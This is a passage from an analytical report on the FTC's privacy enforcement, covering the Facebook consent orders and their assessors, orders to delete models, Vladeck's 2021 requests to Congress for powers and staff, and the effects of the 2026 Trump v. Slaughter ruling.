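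Chopra also said that Facebook did not have to make any material changes to its business practices. That is too strong, since the order banned it from using security phone numbers for advertising and required it to cut off developers who could not justify their need for data. But he is right that the order did not limit how much data Facebook could collect for its own advertising business. The fine was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or roughly a month's worth. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, told Consumer Reports that the fine alone was "probably not enough to change behavior."

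Vladeck took a much more favorable view. In *Testimony of David C. Vladeck* (2021), he called the 2019 settlement "the strictest consent decree ever entered anywhere" and cited it as proof of how well the agency performed with limited money. He and Chopra were judging different things, since an order can be stricter than any before it and still leave a very profitable business largely unchanged.

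### How the FTC checks compliance

Under the 2012 order, Facebook hired a third-party assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, instead of the FTC inspecting the company. The firm examined Facebook's privacy program every two years and reported on whether it met the order's requirements. *Audit Approved of Facebook Policies, Even After Cambridge Analytica Leak* (2018), a New York Times article, reports that the firm approved Facebook's policies after the leak, and describes what critics saw as the essential weakness of relying on an outside assessor.

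The FTC's press releases called these checks audits, but IAPP explains that they were only "assessments." An assessor may accept a standard that the company sets, whereas an auditor measures the company against criteria fixed in advance. For example, if Facebook's policy is to act against an app only after someone complains, an assessor can confirm that Facebook follows the policy without asking whether the policy protects Ana. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, similarly argued in a 2018 white paper that an assessor could certify a company's program on the basis of the company's own assertion that it was reasonable.

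Facebook's auditor also had a conflict of interest. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out in IAPP's *What the FTC really needs to deal with Facebook* that Facebook chose and paid the auditor. He found it hard to imagine such an auditor reporting serious violations to the FTC.

In his 2021 testimony, Vladeck acknowledged that he had been director when the FTC drafted the first Facebook and Google orders. He wrote that nobody discussed having the agency check compliance itself, because it lacked the resources. He conceded that the usefulness of the assessments was "subject to debate," but said they had worked "reasonably well" in about 70 data breach cases. He gave no figures to support this claim, but it is plausible, because an assessor can more easily test whether a company encrypts its passwords than judge whether its privacy choices are reasonable.

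The agency's own supervision was limited. At the hearing transcribed in *Protecting Consumer Privacy* (Cantwell, 2021), Vladeck said that a division of about 45 people oversaw more than 1,000 orders, an average of at least 22 each. "I was a triage nurse for four years," he said. The FTC also had no technologists who could spend time looking closely at what Facebook was doing.

Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told the same hearing that many assessments were "just checklists" and that the agency sometimes had to ask for them. Citing a former enforcement staff member, he added that the FTC rarely read the assessments. The lawyers who monitored social media companies were also responsible for checking the labels on bed linen.

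Vladeck therefore proposed that a new FTC bureau supervise technology companies directly. It would communicate more often and more thoroughly with companies under orders, so that it could judge "in real-time" whether they were complying. With a check every two years, a company can introduce a harmful feature, profit from it and drop it before anyone looks. Closer supervision might have caught Facebook's alleged removal of the disclosure in late 2012, since anyone who regularly opened the settings page could have noticed it. But it would not have settled whether sharing data with friends' apps broke the order, because that depended on the order's wording.

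### Orders to delete models

In some cases the FTC has tried to take away what a company gained from data it should not have had. The best-known early example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The feature was on by default for most users, and for a time they could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It used some users' photos to develop facial recognition technology.

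Everalbum paid no fine, but the order required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. If it had only had to delete the photos, it could have kept the models and algorithms, the most valuable thing it made from them. The FTC had included a similar requirement in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica and did so again with Rite Aid in 2023.

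This remedy can make a first violation expensive even when the FTC has no power to impose a fine. It may also be easier to supervise than a privacy program, because deletion happens once. The FTC still needs a way to confirm that the company has not kept a copy.

Deletion would be harder to justify for a model that learned from billions of documents if the company had obtained only a few thousand of them wrongly. Deleting the whole model could cost the company far more than it gained from those documents, and removing only their influence is technically difficult. Everalbum settled, so its case does not show how a court would treat that problem. Vladeck does not appear to have written about model deletion.

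### The dispute over long-running orders

In May 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the Facebook order again, telling Meta, Facebook's parent company, to show why the agency should not change the terms. According to the FTC, the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, a coalition of advocates quoted the assessor's view that the program needed "substantial additional work."

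An assessor had thus done what Brookman found hard to imagine. The 2020 order had made this more likely by letting the FTC approve or remove the assessor and requiring the assessor to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said. The public still could not judge the findings, because, as Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) noted, the FTC had redacted so much of the document that it was unclear what the gaps were.

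The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of children and teenagers on any of its services. It also wanted to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023) objects that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches on Facebook." The proposal would have brought oversight closer to real time, as Vladeck wanted, but would have given the power to a private firm rather than FTC staff. Meta (2024) filed its 179-page formal response on April 1 of that year. The FTC does not appear to have made a final decision since.

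By 2026 some of the pressure in Congress was in the other direction. At a hearing on April 15, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made reform of consent decrees a priority. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) quotes his complaint that the FTC had imposed multi-decade orders that "go far beyond correcting for any alleged misdeed." The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* records him saying that such orders "read more like legislation than case-specific remedies." In his view, companies often accept them, even if they dispute the charges, because a public fight would damage their reputations. The FTC had set aside one order, against Rytr, a few months earlier.

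Others on the committee thought the agency was too lenient. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FTC Oversight Hearing Transcript* (2026) includes a statement criticizing the FTC for settling with the dating services Match and OkCupid without refunds or penalties.

Cruz has a point that 20 years of reports may be a heavy burden for a small company after a single mistake. Technology also changes so much in that time that some terms become useless. But the Facebook case shows the risk of shorter orders. If the 2012 order had lasted five years, it would have expired in August 2017, seven months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The FTC might still have pursued earlier violations, but it could not have penalized Facebook under the order for data sharing after it expired, which allegedly continued until June 2018. Vladeck does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2023 proposal or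 Cruz's call for reform.

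## The powers, money and staff Vladeck asked Congress for

Vladeck testified about the FTC twice in 2021, to a House subcommittee in July and to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The July hearing, transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Transforming the FTC* (2023), covered 16 bills. The September hearing was mainly about a proposal from Democrats to give the agency $1 billion for a new bureau on privacy and data security. Vladeck supported the money and the bureau but told both committees that the FTC's legal powers were too weak.

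### Why he thought Section 5 was not enough

Vladeck told the Senate that Section 5 works against many "egregious privacy harms" but cannot stop "more insidious practices that go beyond unfairness and deception." He did not name these practices. He had urged the FTC in 2015 to use unfairness more, so a senator could fairly have asked why doing so would not be enough.

Two other witnesses gave more specific answers. Soltani (2021), in *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani*, pointed to data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. A broker makes these people no promises that it could break, and courts have not usually treated a loss of privacy as the kind of injury that an unfairness claim requires. Ohlhausen (2021), in *Congress Should Enact a National, Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Framework*, thought the FTC probably could not use Section 5 to require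 companies to show people their data and correct mistakes in it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people those rights over credit files, but no general federal law extends them to other data. Ohlhausen had been the FTC's acting chair under President Trump, so the complaint came from both political sides.

Vladeck also objected that the FTC has to make most of its policy by bringing cases. His example was a wave of companies that charged people in debt for help they never got. "We brought a lot of cases, but we didn't make much headway," he told the House, because each case closed one scam and left others just like it. The FTC then wrote a rule under a telemarketing law, and by his account it drove out all the bad actors, who now risked penalties the first time the agency caught them. (The transcript dates the scams to 2019, but the rule is from 2010.)

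That is a good argument for rules, but it does not quite support the power Vladeck wanted. Congress had already told the FTC to write rules on telemarketing, using the ordinary procedure. He wanted to use that procedure for every unfair or deceptive practice. His opponents preferred narrow instructions like the telemarketing one, which had worked against the debt relief companies.

His other complaint was that a company loses almost nothing for a first privacy violation. This slightly overstates the problem, since an order eight months earlier had required Everalbum to delete its facial recognition models. But a company that has sold its data and built no models from it has much less to lose.

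### Why refunds do not repair a privacy violation

Fines would matter less if the FTC could get victims their money back, but the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling ended the agency's quickest way of doing that in April 2021. Vladeck argued that refunds would not have helped privacy victims even if the FTC had won, because the company in a privacy case has misused personal data, "which, unlike money, cannot be refunded or restored."

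A case that Dufault, of the App Association, had mentioned at the House hearing illustrates the problem. The FTC alleged that Flo, an app for tracking periods and fertility, had passed users' health data to companies such as Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. A woman who used the free version had paid nothing, so Flo had no payment to refund. Flo could tell the other companies to destroy the data, as its settlement required, but could not undo what they had already done with it.

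This is a strong argument against relying on refunds, but money can still compensate people for things nobody can give back. Courts award damages for ruined reputations and lost limbs. Ohlhausen wanted Congress to make it easier for the FTC to get compensation to the victims of privacy violations. It is hard to choose a sum, though, when the harm is that strangers may know a woman is pregnant. A fine avoids that problem because it only has to be large enough to deter the company.

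### The requests

Vladeck made four main requests, each meant to fill one of these gaps:

- **Ordinary rulemaking.** A House bill, H.R. 4447, would have let the FTC write rules on unfair or deceptive practices by notice and comment. According to The Lobby News' *21st Century FTC Act*, it would have removed the main extra steps of Magnuson-Moss rulemaking.
- **Fines for first violations.** The same bill would have allowed these. Vladeck thought they were especially important for digital harms.
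- **A technology bureau.** It would investigate technology companies and supervise those under orders, using staff who understood the products.
- **A comprehensive privacy law.** This would cover the practices that Section 5 cannot reach. Vladeck's alternative was for Congress to delegate more power to the FTC.

He also asked the House to extend the FTC's authority to telephone companies and nonprofits. That would have covered the International Baccalaureate's grading algorithm. He wanted the FTC to be able to seek penalties in court without going through the Justice Department, partly to save work and partly because relying on the department could compromise the agency's independence from the president.

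The bureau would have taken over the FTC's privacy division and hired engineers, designers and other technical experts. Vladeck thought the agency needed "several multiples of ten." In an 18-day trial against a company called Commerce Planet, the FTC hired an outside expert to testify that the company had designed its disclosures so that customers would miss them. The judge found her persuasive and ruled for the agency. But outside experts are expensive, and the FTC rarely hires them in consumer protection cases.

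Asked about AI at the House hearing, Vladeck called the risks "enormous." He mentioned algorithmic bias and prices based on personal characteristics, and said the FTC might fall behind without more technologists. He also hoped the agency could use AI to spot scams before they hurt many people.

Soltani supported the bureau but wanted it to cover technology and data generally, because problems like algorithmic bias do not fit neatly under "privacy." He also complained that the FTC had put its technologists in the unit that maintains computers for litigation, which kept them away from the people making decisions, a problem that money alone would not fix.

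### Whether the figures hold up

Vladeck's case for more staff relies on comparisons with the past and with other countries. He said the FTC had 1,719 staff in 1980, 894 in 1989 and 1,128 in 2020, and the FTC's table confirms the first two figures. The 2020 figure is about two-thirds of the 1980 one, while the number of statutes the agency enforced had grown from about 30 to more than 80.

Using 1980 as the baseline helps his argument because the agency's staff was then near its peak (the table shows 1,746 in 1979). Measured from 1989, its staff had grown by 26%. The year 1980 also came at the end of the decade of rulemaking that Beales and Muris criticized, and someone who thinks the agency was too big then will not see its old size as a target.

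His budget figure is harder to defend. Vladeck wrote that the FTC in 2020 had "only a thirty percent greater budget" than 40 years earlier. The budget was $66 million in 1980 and, according to the FTC's newer figures, $331 million in 2020. Consumer prices roughly tripled over that period, so the 1980 budget was worth about $207 million in 2020 money. After inflation, the increase was about 60%.

Vladeck was right that the economy had grown faster than the FTC. By his figures, gross domestic product rose about sevenfold, from just under $3 trillion to $21 trillion, before adjusting for inflation. The FTC's budget fell by about a third relative to the economy.

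In 2020 prices, the FTC's budget per employee rose from about $121,000 in 1980 to $293,000 in 2020. Vladeck said earlier budget increases had mostly gone to mandatory pay rises and infrastructure. If that continued, extra money would increase the number of staff by a smaller proportion than it increased the budget.

Separate figures from USAFacts show the FTC's inflation-adjusted spending falling from $274 million in 1980 to $119 million in 2025. These figures subtract the fees the agency collects, so they do not measure how much money the FTC has to work with.

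Vladeck counted 61 privacy staff, almost all of them lawyers. Soltani said at the same hearing that the privacy division had about 40 attorneys and a handful of technologists. The figures may differ because Vladeck took his from a budget document. Vladeck believed the FTC had never had more than ten technologists at once, which roughly matches Soltani's statement that he had built the number up to about ten by 2016.

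Vladeck also compared the United States with Ireland, whose data protection regulator had 145 staff for about 5 million people. At that rate, he said, the United States would have more than 9,600 people working on privacy. The arithmetic is correct, but Ireland is a poor comparison because Google, Meta and other American companies have their European headquarters there, and EU law makes the Irish regulator the lead supervisor of many of them for the whole bloc. Measured against the EU's roughly 450 million people, its staff would be equivalent to only about 107 in the United States, though that figure is too low because every other EU country has a regulator too.

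Larger countries make a better comparison. The table uses Vladeck's figures for Ireland and France and Soltani's for Germany.

| Regulator | Staff | Equivalent for the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 145 | about 9,700 |
| Germany | 745 | about 3,000 |
| France | 255 | about 1,300 |
| FTC privacy division | 61 | 61 |

State attorneys general and other federal agencies also handle privacy cases, so 61 understates the American effort. But Vladeck's conclusion holds even without Ireland in the comparison, because at the French rate the United States would still have more privacy staff than the entire FTC had in 2020.

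Soltani's account of the FTC's workload is more useful than any of this for judging what the agency would accomplish with more people. He said a privacy case can occupy a third to a half of the division when a company fights it instead of settling. Companies' lawyers know this and advise clients to be aggressive when the agency is busy. Two or three such cases at once could leave almost nobody to start a new investigation.

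Vladeck also argued that the FTC pays for itself. "If the FTC were a company, we'd all want to buy stock in it," he told the Senate (Hendrix, 2021, *Senators Agree FTC Needs New Resources & Staff to Police Privacy*). The Facebook penalty alone would have funded the agency for 15 years at its 2020 budget. But penalties of that size are very rare, and an agency that measured its success by income might neglect scams whose victims are poor.

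### What the other side accepted

The four Senate witnesses agreed more than the party divide suggests. All of them said the FTC needed more resources. Ohlhausen also agreed with Vladeck about fines for first violations, but only for violations of a new privacy law, which companies could read to see what was forbidden. Vladeck also wanted these fines for violations of Section 5, which is much vaguer.

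They disagreed about rulemaking. Ohlhausen said Congress had created the slower Magnuson-Moss procedure to restrain the FTC's broad power over unfair and deceptive practices. She warned that an FTC privacy rule might not override state laws, and so would add to the requirements companies already had to follow. According to Hendrix, she also worried that a rule could make it harder for Congress to pass a law.

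The App Association took a similar position. Its president, Morgan Reed, told the Senate that the country needed a national privacy law and that Congress should give the FTC new authority. Dufault had told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the association wanted Congress to define the privacy and security requirements first, and then let the FTC make rules and impose fines within them. Otherwise, small companies might face "180-degree shifts from administration to administration."

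Vladeck's answer to the first part of this was that businesses complain that the FTC gives them too little guidance, and a public rule would tell them exactly what to do. He added that notice-and-comment rulemaking includes extra protections for small businesses and that courts often review the resulting rules closely. His answer on stability was weaker, because a new administration can use the same procedure to replace a rule.

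The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) objected more to the FTC's conduct. In a letter to the House subcommittee, it accused the agency of a "take votes now, talk policy later" approach. On July 1, 2021, the commissioners had voted along party lines to simplify the agency's own procedures for Magnuson-Moss rulemaking. They dropped a required staff report and gave the FTC's chair control over who presided over hearings, which administrative law judges had previously done. The Chamber thought it unwise to give more power to an agency that, as *AMG* had just shown, had exceeded its authority for years. Lina Khan, then the chair, told the House that the FTC had sometimes "handicapped itself" with steps Congress never required.

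Almost everyone wanted a privacy law, but they disagreed about what should come first and whether the law should override state laws. The App Association and Ohlhausen wanted one national standard. Soltani, who had helped write California's privacy laws, wanted states to remain free to go further. Vladeck told the House that courts might eventually strike down conflicting state laws, which he called one of many good reasons for Congress to act.

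### What became of the requests

Congress has enacted none of Vladeck's four main requests. H.R. 4447, which would have allowed ordinary rulemaking and general fines for first violations, went no further than the subcommittee, according to The Lobby News. The House halved the $1 billion for the bureau to $500 million and passed it in November 2021 as part of President Biden's Build Back Better bill, which the Senate never passed. A House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it.

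Congress has not restored the FTC's power to recover money under Section 13(b) either. The House passed a bill to restore it shortly before the July 2021 hearing, but the Senate did not. Supporters were trying again with a new bill in 2026.

The FTC did some of what Vladeck wanted under its existing powers. In August 2022 it began a Magnuson-Moss rulemaking on "commercial surveillance," asking the public 95 questions about data collection, security and automated decisions. The agency had not proposed a rule when Khan left in early 2025, and her successors have shown little interest in such broad rules. In February 2023 the FTC also created an Office of Technology, whose staff advise the rest of the agency. That addressed Soltani's complaint about where the agency's technologists were placed, but the office is much smaller than the bureau Vladeck had in mind and does not bring its own cases.

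Khan also asked Congress for more money. According to Auto Remarketing's *FTC goes to Congress seeking additional $160M in annual funding*, she wanted 310 more staff and, like Vladeck, complained that the agency was smaller than in 1980. The National Taxpayers Union's *The Specter of 1970s Era FTC Should Haunt Congressional Appropriators* used the same history to argue against her and noted that no commissioner was left to dissent after the last Republican resigned.

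The FTC's staff reached 1,292 in 2024, then dropped to 1,225 in 2025. Its budget fell from $425.7 million in 2025 to $383.6 million in 2026. Even before adjusting for inflation, the 2026 budget is smaller than the proposed $389 million that Vladeck called "wholly inadequate" in 2021.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the case for a stronger FTC

Vladeck had told the House that fears of the FTC abusing its power were an "old canard," partly because a bipartisan commission was "a real bulwark against overreaching." If the commissioners split 3-2 over a rule, he said, a court would be skeptical of it. He also pointed to judicial review and to Congress's power to overturn rules.

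President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Bedoya, on March 18, 2025. Gavil and Kovacic pointed out in *A Defense of the “For Cause” Termination Provisions* (2025) that the FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on June 29, 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Expands President’s Power to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026). The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that also concerned an FTC commissioner. Kovacic explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Foreseeability of Disruptive Policy Events* (2026) that the ruling extends to the heads of other independent agencies, though Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* notes that the Court left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

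The decision left the FTC's powers over companies intact but gave the president much more control over how the agency uses them. A president can now remove the minority commissioners and leave their seats empty. Courts would then have no 3-2 vote to make them suspicious, and the agency would lose the most important of Vladeck's internal safeguards. The courts and Congress could still intervene, but usually only after the FTC had acted.

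Former officials disagree about how much the old protection mattered. At an August 2026 conference summarized in the American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Slaughter said it had encouraged compromise and let commissioners publish dissents without fear of losing their jobs. Jon Leibowitz, the FTC's chairman during Vladeck's time there, said independence had let the agency examine the privacy policies of companies like Facebook without White House interference. Ohlhausen credited the FTC's customs more than the law and said some had begun to break down under President Biden. Bilal Sayyed, another former FTC official, said that many agencies work well even though the president can fire their leaders.

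Recent events give some support to the worry about political use. A speaker at the conference cited a court's finding that the FTC had violated the First Amendment by targeting the political speech of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. Shortly after the ruling, the agency also issued a policy statement on AI. According to *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026), the statement asserted that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, and it closely followed the administration's AI agenda. The FTC could therefore use Section 5, the broad provision Vladeck wanted to strengthen, to block consumer protections passed by states.

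The ruling affects each of his requests differently. General rulemaking and fines under Section 5 now look riskier, because a president could influence both what counts as unfair and which companies the FTC pursues. Dufault's warning about sudden shifts between administrations is also more persuasive now. Letting the FTC go to court without the Justice Department would still avoid duplicated work, but the argument for it is weaker because the president can now control both agencies. The case for a detailed privacy law is less affected, because Congress, not the FTC, would decide most of what the law forbids. Technologists would still be useful, but the president's appointees would decide which companies they investigated.

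Vladeck has apparently not said publicly what he thinks of the ruling or whether it changes his advice. A new AI agency would face the same problem. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the decision rules out the popular idea of a federal AI regulator free from presidential control.

Congress could also let more parties enforce the law. In 2021, Soltani asked for a new privacy law that both states and consumers could sue under. Slaughter said at the conference that she used to accept limits on private lawsuits because she expected federal enforcement to be enough, but no longer did. Ohlhausen supported state enforcement in 2021 but opposed private suits for statutory or punitive damages, which she said mostly benefit lawyers. In August 2026 she was still asking Congress to give the FTC clearer direction.
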